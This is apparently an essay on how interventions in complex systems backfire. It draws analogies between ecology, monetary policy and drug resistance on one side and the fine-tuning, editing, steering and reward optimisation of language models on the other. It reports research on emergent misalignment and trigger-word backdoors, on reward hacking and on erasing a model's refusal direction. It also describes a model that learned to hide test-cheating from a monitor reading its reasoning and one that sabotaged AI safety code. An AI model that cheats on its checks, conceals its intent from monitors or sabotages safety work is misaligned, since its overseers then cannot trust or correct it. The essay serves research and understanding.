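The newest evidence comes from intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, including Steinhardt, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reversed what the previous layer had added. On a similarity scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If both outputs were the same size,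 the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

To check that the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers varied the strength of the first layer's output in the second layer's input. Doubling it made the second layer oppose it more, and weakening it reduced the opposition, roughly in proportion. When they removed it, the second layer often added some of the missing content back, most strongly in the early layers. The second layer cancelled many of the strongest components of the first layer's output almost completely, but amplified others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer outputs several readings of a word and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this directly.

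The pattern comes from training. In OLMo 7B, an open model with saved checkpoints, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had started to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that. So gradient descent produced a mechanism that counteracts part of what the network itself does, presumably because this lowers the loss.

This could affect steering, in which someone amplifies a pattern of activations that represents a concept, to try to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. Earlier research found that steering may require up to ten times the pattern's normal maximum activation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the next layer may be correcting the amplified pattern, and they note that its ability to do so begins to weaken once the earlier layer's output more than doubles. This explanation is an inference from two separate findings. They also propose avoiding the problem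 by steering along directions that the next layer does not correct.

Self-repair makes it harder to find out what a part does, but it is less clear that it makes a network harder to change. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by ablation can also ablate the parts that take over. This may be laborious, because Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons did the repairing on different prompts. For one head in a small model, no single neuron was among the ten most active repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Training doesn't require anyone to find the backups, because if a spare head keeps producing the unwanted answer, the loss stays high and gradient descent adjusts that head along with everything else that contributes.

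### Reversion after fine-tuning

Resistance to training itself would therefore be a more serious problem, and *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) reports something like it. The paper claims that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that they tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further.

In one experiment, they saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones was easier, in that the loss was lower. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma models towards a desired behaviour, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then trained them on examples of the opposite. Performance fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. The initial fall was faster in models that had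 seen more of the desired examples. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

In their theoretical explanation, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. They derive that when new data compete for the model's capacity, compression of the small fine-tuning set should worsen far more than compression of the large pretraining set, roughly in inverse proportion to their sizes. The derivation assumes an idealised compressor fitted to all the data together, whereas developers train in stages, so it gives a reason to expect the effect but does not determine how large it is in practice.

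Both experiments have more ordinary explanations. In the first, the two directions use different target texts, and the earlier model's answers may be easier to predict. In the second, a model that starts higher should fall faster at first. Suppose two models score 90 and 70, and training on opposite examples pulls both towards 50, closing a quarter of the gap at each step. The first model loses 10 points in the first step and the second loses 5, even with no extra pull towards pretrained behaviour. To show such a pull, an experiment would have to find a fall faster than the higher starting score explains, or a return to pretrained behaviour that the new examples do not themselves teach.

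The pressure to revert in that experiment also came from outside the model, since the researchers supplied examples of the behaviour they wanted to bring back. If they had stopped after the first round of fine-tuning, the weights would have stayed the same and nothing would have been undone. A widened road, by contrast, fills with traffic even if the city does nothing more. On this evidence, fine-tuned models have something closer to inertia, because pretraining has shaped them much more than fine-tuning has, and it does not take much training to move them back. Ji and colleagues' results therefore give no single percentage to compare with the elasticity for roads, because the amount of reversion depends on how much contrary training somebody applies.

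Training on unrelated material is a fairer test, because it doesn't teach the old behaviour directly. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions and found that the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. This is much closer to the policy resistance a developer would experience, since a safety measure weakens while people are working on something else. But it still doesn't show that anything in the model acts to restore the old behaviour. The new examples contain few or no refusals, and a behaviour that isn't reinforced can fade when the weights that support it change for other reasons.

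A model could resist an intervention more actively by behaving differently during training to keep its goals, or by learning to satisfy a score without changing in the intended way. Each possibility needs its own evidence. An obvious remedy for plain reversion is to keep some of the earlier fine-tuning examples in the later training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with safety examples, and it reduced the damage but did not remove it.

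## Side effects of narrow changes

An intervention can work as planned and still do damage elsewhere. Sealers had brought cats to Macquarie Island, an Australian territory about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica, by about 1820, and rabbits followed in the 1870s. In the early 1970s, a researcher estimated that the cats were killing 60,000 seabirds a year. The Tasmanian parks service eventually set out to remove them, and the last cat died in 2000. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) reported that rabbit numbers then rose substantially and that grazing changed the vegetation across the whole island. This happened even though managers were still using the Myxoma virus to control the rabbits. The paper put the cost of further conservation work at more than A$24 million.

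In the proposed chain, cats ate rabbits, rabbits ate plants, and plants held the steep slopes together. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*, rabbits made the erosion worse, and one landslide killed hundreds of king penguins.

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, objected that there was little evidence that cats had ever controlled the rabbits effectively. Rabbits became established when cats were already on the island, and they were abundant in the 1970s, before the virus arrived. Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore*, later estimated the population at more than 350,000 in the late 1970s, under 30,000 through the 1980s and early 1990s, and about 221,000 at a second peak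 around 2005. Dowding and colleagues thought the main change around 2000 was in the supply of the virus. The laboratory made its last batch in October 2000, and rangers used it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. The plants had also been growing back for twenty years, so the rabbits had plenty to eat. Dowding and colleagues still listed the loss of the cats as a possible contributor to the rabbits' increase.

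Two possible limits on the rabbit population therefore failed at almost the same time, so comparing rabbit numbers before and after can't separate their effects. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues tried to separate them statistically in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, using the number of rabbits that rangers had hit each year with virus-soaked pellets. They attributed about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits to the loss of the cats, depending on the population estimates used, and judged the effect of the virus to be small.

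The judgement about the virus is hard to accept, because the model measures its effect per pellet. With the lower population estimates, removing all the cats multiplied rabbit numbers by about 1.46, while one fewer hit multiplied them by less than 1.001. But on the same coefficients, about 485 fewer hits in a year would increase rabbit numbers as much as removing every cat, and Bergstrom and colleagues plot the annual totals on an axis that runs to 1,600. Removing the cats probably contributed to the damage, but the data don't show how much.

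The 1996 plan for removing the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase and included money for the virus used to control them. Managers did not foresee that they would lose this means of control. Both sides also agree that the cats had to be removed. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years.

### How interaction spreads an effect

Suppose that each part of a system affects k others and passes on a fraction s of any change in itself. A change of 1 in one part then causes k × s of change among its neighbours, (k × s)² among their neighbours, and so on. If k × s is below 1, the sum is:

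total change = 1 ÷ (1 − k × s)

If a change to one part of a system changes each of its three neighbours by 0.2 times as much, and those changes spread in the same way, an initial change of size 1 leads to a total change of 2.5, of which 1.5 is side effect. This total adds up the size of every change and ignores the possibility that some cancel out. If each part has only one neighbour, the total is 1.25 and the side effect is 0.25. Modularity limits side effects in this way, by removing or weakening connections.

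The formula also supports the reply to Steinhardt that the separation of powers, though imperfect, may still have prevented much harm. In the example above, halving every connection's strength from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the side effect from 1.5 to about 0.43, so a half-successful attempt at modularity would prevent about 70% of the side effect. The benefit is largest in densely connected systems, where Steinhardt considered modularity hardest to achieve.

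### Shared activations and shared weights

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, points out that developers choose how a network learns but not how it arranges what it learns. The idea that a network can spread one concept over many units dates back to 1986, according to the survey. In language models, researchers often find that a feature, such as a topic or a tone, corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across many neurons.

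A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the directions that represent them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed small networks learning to do this when each feature was rarely present. With two neurons and three features, the directions can point 120° apart. To read off a feature, a later layer measures how far the activations point in that feature's direction. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes the two false readings.

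The arrangement works until somebody intervenes. If B is present with strength 1 and a researcher adds A with strength 2, the reading for B falls from 1 to 0. Directions can overlap much less in large models. Two random directions among 4,096 neurons typically overlap by about 0.016 instead of 0.5, but a strong push along one of them still slightly disturbs a great many others.

Neural networks also share weights between tasks. For example, a network might do two tasks, with outputs s + a and s + b, where s, a and b are weights that start at zero. If a developer trains only the first task, with a target of 1, the slope of the squared error is −2 for both s and a, so one step of size 0.25 raises each to 0.5. The first output is now correct, but the second has also moved to 0.5. If the developer had frozen s and used a step size of 0.5, a would have risen to 1 and the second output would have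 stayed at zero.

This spillover is usually the purpose of training. A model that learns politeness from English examples should also be polite in French, and if nothing were shared between languages, developers would have to teach it separately in each one. They can't just minimise sharing, because they need the lesson to spread to French answers without also spreading somewhere harmful. The training examples are the only information gradient descent has for separating useful spread from harmful spread.

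### Emergent misalignment

The best-documented case of a narrow change spreading harmfully in language models is what Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment, which followed the insecure-code training. The insecure answers in the training data came without comment or explanation. On new coding tasks, GPT-4o went from rarely writing insecure code to doing so more than 80% of the time.

Betley and colleagues trained several comparison models to find out what in the data caused the spread to other topics. One learned from secure code, another learned to comply with harmful requests, and a third learned from the same insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. None became misaligned in a similar way. The third is the most informative comparison because its training answers were the same as those that had caused the misalignment.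 The researchers infer that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer, which is malicious if the user doesn't know the code is vulnerable but helpful if a teacher has asked for it.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a general loss of safety training. The model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and the model trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad hostility.

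Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on the resulting numbers, leaving out the instruction. The data frequently contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Other researchers have produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

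Betley and colleagues report that the effect is nearly absent in weaker models but appears in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to their selected questions and about 50% of those from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. More capable models may therefore generalize more broadly from the same data. This would be an unwelcome trend, but the evidence comes from a small number of models that are now more than a year old.

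Stopping training early does not look like a remedy. Betley and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 steps during training. The models learning secure and insecure code diverged first in the code they wrote and then, after about 40 steps, in their answers to the general questions. The insecure-code model was still improving at that point, so a developer who stopped there would avoid most of the misalignment but would have a model that had not finished learning its task.

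### Why the lesson spreads

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code has this effect because it erodes the internal structures that keep a model aligned. This can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions and behave well, so it had little alignment to erode. It answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a template for a web application. In that setting it often gave misaligned answers, at a higher rate than the version that had received the later training.

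The evidence better supports the view that pretraining has already given the model a general representation of bad behaviour, which fine-tuning strengthens. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of a misaligned Qwen model with those of the original and extracted a single direction. Removing this direction greatly reduced misalignment in that model and in others fine-tuned on different harmful data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that they associate with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

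If a broad direction already exists, using it may be the easiest way to fit the new examples. The blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (Intelligibberish, 2026) summarises a later paper that tested this idea. The researchers found that general misalignment achieved a lower loss and was more robust to disturbance than misalignment confined to the training topic. They also reported that AI safety experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted that the misalignment would spread.

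This mechanism differs from the one on Macquarie Island, where the effect passed from cats to rabbits to plants, and each step took time and depended on conditions such as the supply of virus. In the network, most of the changes in behaviour seem to have one common cause. They look like many separate side effects to someone reading the answers because people do not normally group coding, marriage advice and the rule of AI over humans together, though the model's activations apparently do something close to that.

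### Undoing and preventing the spread

When side effects share one cause, developers can intervene in one place. Wang and colleagues found that the activity of the toxic-character feature could predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned, so a developer could check the feature before asking the model any questions. They also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour, whereas Betley and colleagues had used 6,000 examples to produce the bad behaviour.

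Developers can also keep the undesirable data and prevent the bad behavior from spreading beyond the narrow task. The comparison in which users requested insecure code suggested how, since changing the request was enough to prevent the spread. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general method. The researchers added an instruction to behave badly during fine-tuning, such as one describing the assistant as malicious, and removed it for testing. The model still learned the narrow task but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. A plausible reason is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

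*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method. The researchers added the direction for an undesirable trait to the model's activations during training and removed it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, training put less pressure on the weights to encode it. This limited the change in the model's character and did little harm to its general abilities.

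These remedies depend on somebody noticing the problem or suspecting the data, and the problem can be hard to notice. Betley and colleagues produced models that gave misaligned answers only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. Some models that showed no misalignment on the ordinary questions did show it when asked to answer in the form of Python code. A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have judged these models safe and had no reason to apply a remedy.

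### Editing facts and steering activations

Fine-tuning leaves gradient descent to decide which weights to change. In direct editing, researchers choose the weights and calculate the change. The best-known method comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It treats part of one layer as a lookup table, in which a pattern of activations representing a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, serves as a key and retrieves facts about that subject. The simplest edit changes the weights just enough for this key to retrieve a new value, such as a location in Rome. Any other key then retrieves a partly altered value:

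change for another subject = intended change × overlap between the two keys

The overlap is 1 for an identical key and 0 for a key with nothing in common. If the key for the Louvre overlaps with the key for the Eiffel Tower by 0.1, a tenth of the change also applies to the Louvre. Meng and colleagues' full method reduces this side effect by also accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text.

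The researchers measured spillover by asking the model about related subjects whose answers should not have changed. The unedited GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, preferred the true answer to the newly inserted one in about 78% of these cases. After an edit, it did so in about 75%. When the researchers instead taught it the same fact by fine-tuning one layer without constraints, the rate fell to about 40%. On this test, at least, choosing the weights deliberately prevented nearly all the spillover that fine-tuning had caused.

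*Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) found more side effects with a harder test, which put the edited statement before the question about a neighbouring subject. After reading that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, edited models became far more likely to place other landmarks there too. Edits can also spread too little. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) reports that edited models often fail to update facts that logically follow from the new one. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, it must also be in Italy. The same edit can therefore make a model misplace the Louvre without changing which country it gives for the Eiffel Tower, because overlap between activation patterns only roughly matches logical implication.

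Side effects also accumulate. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) repeatedly edited the same model. It gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, and then a single edit could make it collapse. Later that year, Gupta and other colleagues traced the sudden collapses to an irregularity in how the original software implemented the method, and a corrected version avoided them. The gradual losses are therefore better evidence of shared weights than the collapses, which resembled an ecological tipping point but were much closer to an ordinary bug.

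Steering adds a vector to the activations without changing the weights. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds the vector by averaging the difference in activations between paired examples that do and do not show a behaviour. The researchers found only a small loss on a broad test of knowledge. Others have measured larger losses. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a feature connected with refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The model became better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers, but its scores on general tests fell, including on questions unrelated to safety. Chen and colleagues found that steering a finished model away from a bad trait could reduce its general ability, which is one reason they preferred to intervene during training.

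The strength of the added vector probably explains much of the difference. In the example with three features and two neurons, adding A with strength 0.2 lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.9, which may not matter, whereas a strength of 2 lowers it to 0. If later layers partly correct for the added vector, as Patrawala and colleagues suspect, researchers have to use a greater strength to get the same result and will disturb more features.

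Removing a direction from a model's activations can have fewer side effects than amplifying one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) erased one direction from the activations of 13 open chat models. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little ability on most other tests. This intervention is precise by the standards of any complex system, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on refusals for safety.

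The three methods also differ in how long their side effects last. A steering vector acts only while the software is adding it, whereas an edit or a round of fine-tuning stays in the weights until somebody reverses it.

### Whether a cheap side effect counts

Macquarie Island's managers later undid the damage. They released a second rabbit virus, dropped poisoned bait from helicopters, and searched for survivors with dogs, as Springer (2016) describes in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*. The governments of Australia and Tasmania committed A$24.7 million in 2007, and the parks service declared the island free of rabbits, rats and mice in 2014. Dowding and colleagues note that managers had long planned to remove these animals anyway, so the money was not simply a cost of removing the cats. The bait also had side effects. Searchers recovered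 more than 2,400 carcasses over two seasons, including those of scavenging seabirds. By 2024 the vegetation had recovered strikingly.

By comparison, a few hundred training examples cost almost nothing. If the ecological difficulty is that a narrow change causes widespread harm that is slow and expensive to repair, emergent misalignment in an unreleased model is not an example. It is closer to a bad edit in a payroll program that the programmer can fix the same afternoon.

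I think this is right about repair but too optimistic about detection. The island's managers knew to count rabbits, but a language model's developer has to guess which of countless behaviours might have changed. Experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that such guesses can be poor, and the trigger-word result shows that testing the right behaviour in the wrong context can miss the change. A fixed list of tests helps. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained Mistral-7B, an open model, to stop refusing requests on one safety topic. It tracked refusals across seven topics and examined whether overlap between topics inside the model could predict where the effect would spread. With a reliable forecast of this kind, developers would know which behaviours to test.

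Repair is also easy only while the developer controls every copy of the model. Retraining the original does not undo the harm once a company has released the model's weights or customers have acted on its bad medical advice. By then the side effects have reached a system that includes people, where they can spread from one part to another, as they did on the island.

### Networks built to be modular

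Some researchers have tried to limit spillover by building networks with fewer shared parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections, which reduces k in the earlier formula. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, they could isolate a small group of neurons and connections that performed the task. These groups were smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

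Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models. They also found it hard to keep sparse models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large commercial models have many billions. Even if sparse models are easier to take apart, the effects of fine-tuning them may not stay local. Testing this would require running an experiment like Betley and colleagues' on sparse models and measuring how far the effects spread.

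Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues in *Gradient Routing* (2024), leaves the connections in place and controls which examples can change which weights. During training, the developer labels some of the data, such as text about virology, and lets that data update only a chosen region of the network. In the two-task example above, this means freezing s while the first task trains. The developer can later remove all of the output learned for that task by deleting a, whereas after ordinary training half of it would remain in s.

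Cloud and colleagues found that the labels could be incomplete, because a region that had begun to specialise tended to absorb related unlabelled material. But the results were sensitive to the choice of data, the choice of region and the strength of the blocking. The separated material also shares less with the rest of the network, so the model loses some of the useful generalisation that sharing provides.

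*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a refined version by training a small model on Wikipedia and removing its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, the method gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than deleting the labelled articles before training. Restoring the knowledge also took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method that removes knowledge by fine-tuning. The separation was imperfect but still useful, as one would expect from the reply to Steinhardt. However, a developer has to choose in advance what to separate, and before 2025 few would have thought to separate insecure code from opinions about whether AI should rule the world.

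## Adaptation to the measure by training, users and other models

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. There are several ways to count money, depending for example on which bank deposits one includes, and each country tended to target the count that had followed national income most steadily. Many of these relationships between money and income soon broke down. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) described Britain's experience with a new approach it adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

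Charles Goodhart of the Bank of England said at a 1975 conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation rather than theory. The observation was still useful because, although the oil shock and rapid inflation of 1973 and 1974 could have disturbed any such regularity, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had targeted. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) describes a comparison across developed economies that also found a difference between targeted and untargeted measures.

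Robert Lucas gave a theoretical reason in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An economic model summarises how people make decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what they expect, so it "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". For example, suppose economists learn from years of one-off tax rebates that households spend 20 cents of each extra dollar. If they apply that figure to a permanent tax cut, they will probably predict too little spending, because households that expect the money to keep coming will spend more of it. Lucas accepted that the same models could forecast well in the short term, but he objected to using them to choose between policies. Economists dispute how often the effect matters in practice. Ericsson and Irons, in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), searched the articles that cited Lucas and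 found almost no empirical demonstrations of it.

Goodhart considers his law somewhat more general than the Lucas critique, because the people who set a target also respond to it. An authority that has announced a target wants to claim success, so it may overlook manipulation that lets it do so. AI developers who publish their models' test scores have a similar incentive.

### Selection without expectations

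Bacteria become resistant to a drug without anticipating the drug. Suppose an infection consists of a billion bacteria, and one in a hundred million happens to carry a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. The antibiotic kills all but about ten. If the survivors double in number every half hour, there are a billion bacteria again after about 13 hours, nearly all resistant.

Luria and Delbrück showed in 1943 that such mutations can arise before the bacteria meet the threat. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each to a virus. Many cultures had few or no survivors and some had a great many, as expected if a mutation sometimes occurred early enough for the resistant bacteria to multiply before exposure. If exposure had caused the resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors.

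These mechanisms call for different remedies, so it matters which one is at work. A government can influence people's expectations by announcing a policy and keeping to it, but this wouldn't work on bacteria, which don't form expectations. A doctor can make resistance less likely by giving two drugs at once. If each drug requires a different mutation and each mutation occurs in one bacterium in a hundred million, the chance that any of the billion bacteria has both is only about one in ten million.

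A neural network adapts to a training score more as bacteria adapt to a drug than as people adapt to monetary policy, because the process doesn't require expectations. Gradient descent favours any change that raises the score, regardless of why it does so, and it works faster than selection among bacteria because it doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. Expectations could also matter if a model can identify when it is in training and what the training is for, but most of the evidence on over-optimisation does not depend on this.

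### Optimising a learned score

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often optimise a language model's answers for the score of a reward model, a network used in place of human raters. Finding out when this stops helping takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and checked them with the gold model.

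They optimised either through reinforcement learning, described earlier, or through best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to the same question and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

To put the results on one scale, they measured how far the optimised answers had moved from what the starting model would have written. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

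KL divergence = average, over answers from the new model, of log(new probability ÷ old probability)

If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and the optimised one gives A 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If optimisation changes nothing, the divergence is zero. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

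Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of this divergence and found that the gold score followed a simple curve under best-of-n selection:

true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here a sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model. The table shows the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.1, with the starting model's reward set to zero.

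| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | about 10⁴⁴ | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5, which is a ÷ 2b, and falls back to zero at d = 10, beyond which the selected answers would be worse than the starting model's. With these values, nobody could sample enough answers to reach the peak. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, so the larger run tested it on new results, but at d = 10 the formula is still a guess. The peak comes much sooner with a worse reward model. If b is 0.25, the true reward is highest when the answer is selected from about 150. Larger reward models had smaller values of b.

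Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If a reward model's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, an answer that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better than average, because high scores partly reflect lucky errors. Under the usual assumptions about noise, though, a higher score still means a better answer on average, so noise can't explain why the true reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training examples, for instance, the reward model would keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps.

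The language model does not adapt during best-of-n selection. Its weights stay fixed, and it writes the same kinds of answers as before. The decline comes from using an imperfect score to choose among those answers. Goodhart's law can therefore apply to a system with no feedback or self-organisation. A recruiter who ranked a million applicants by a flawed test would have the same problem.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and its curve was d × (a − b × log d). The gold score again rose and then fell, but the rise and the fall each took a larger KL divergence than with best-of-n selection. Penalizing movement away from the starting model, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also tried two sizes of language model, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence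 for both, although the larger model might have been expected to exploit the reward model more.

Developers can also renew the measure by collecting fresh judgements on the new model's answers and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate from the formula for reinforcement learning that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final reward, provided a and b stay the same from round to round. Central banks and hospitals make the same correction when they change a target or a drug, but a developer can make it more often.

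### Newer measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models that could. The curves' basic shape has held in later tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. These methods still rely on a proxy, the limited set of recorded preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem of overoptimization either.

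The newest study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), measures how much the best achievable result improves when developers collect more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a larger gold model with 70 billion weights. The peak true reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by about 40%, and increasing it by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons.

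Aouad and colleagues derive the same limit by assuming that each answer's quality is drawn from a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so a chooser who knows nothing about the other answers can do no better than the best of those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The limit applies to any method of choosing. It also implies that developers should let the model move away from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, because moving further risks over-optimisation.

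The law explains 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, but a plain logarithm explains 99.0%, and the test could not distinguish the two. For the larger reward models, the square root fitted better. The slow growth persisted when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They used a gold model rather than people, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers instead of training a model. Even so, the measure fails gradually and along a known curve, so its failure can be forecast unusually well for a system that is supposed to be unpredictable.

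### Reward hacking

Learned scores tend to fail gradually, whereas a score computed by a program may have a flaw that a model can find and exploit fully. Researchers call exploiting such a flaw reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. For example, when METR asked o3 to make a program faster, o3 found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. On a broader set of tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the first set because it could see how those tasks were scored.

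Penalizing signs of cheating can teach a model to hide them, as a complex-systems theorist would predict. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, for instance by making the program quit before the tests ran. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, the model often stated that it intended to cheat. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized reasoning that revealed cheating. With enough further training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it.

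This is the clearest case so far of policy resistance in a network in training. The penalised behaviour partly returned in another form, as the road-widening comparison would suggest, without any people in the loop. As in drug resistance, the penalty removed the cheating that the monitor could recognise and left the cheating that it could not. However, the researchers had left the original incentive in place, because the tests still gave full marks to programs that cheated. Repairing the tests would have been like adding the second drug, although it is hard to find every loophole in advance.

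Reward hacking can also have side effects like those described in the previous section. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks that they knew could be exploited. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks prevented most of the other misbehavior, although the model continued to cheat.

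### Optimisers at the edge of the rules

In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) compare learning systems with companies and call both complex adaptive entities because both seek to optimise something under constraints. This test is looser than Wiesner and Ladyman's, since it doesn't require many interacting parts, and a network in training passes it easily.

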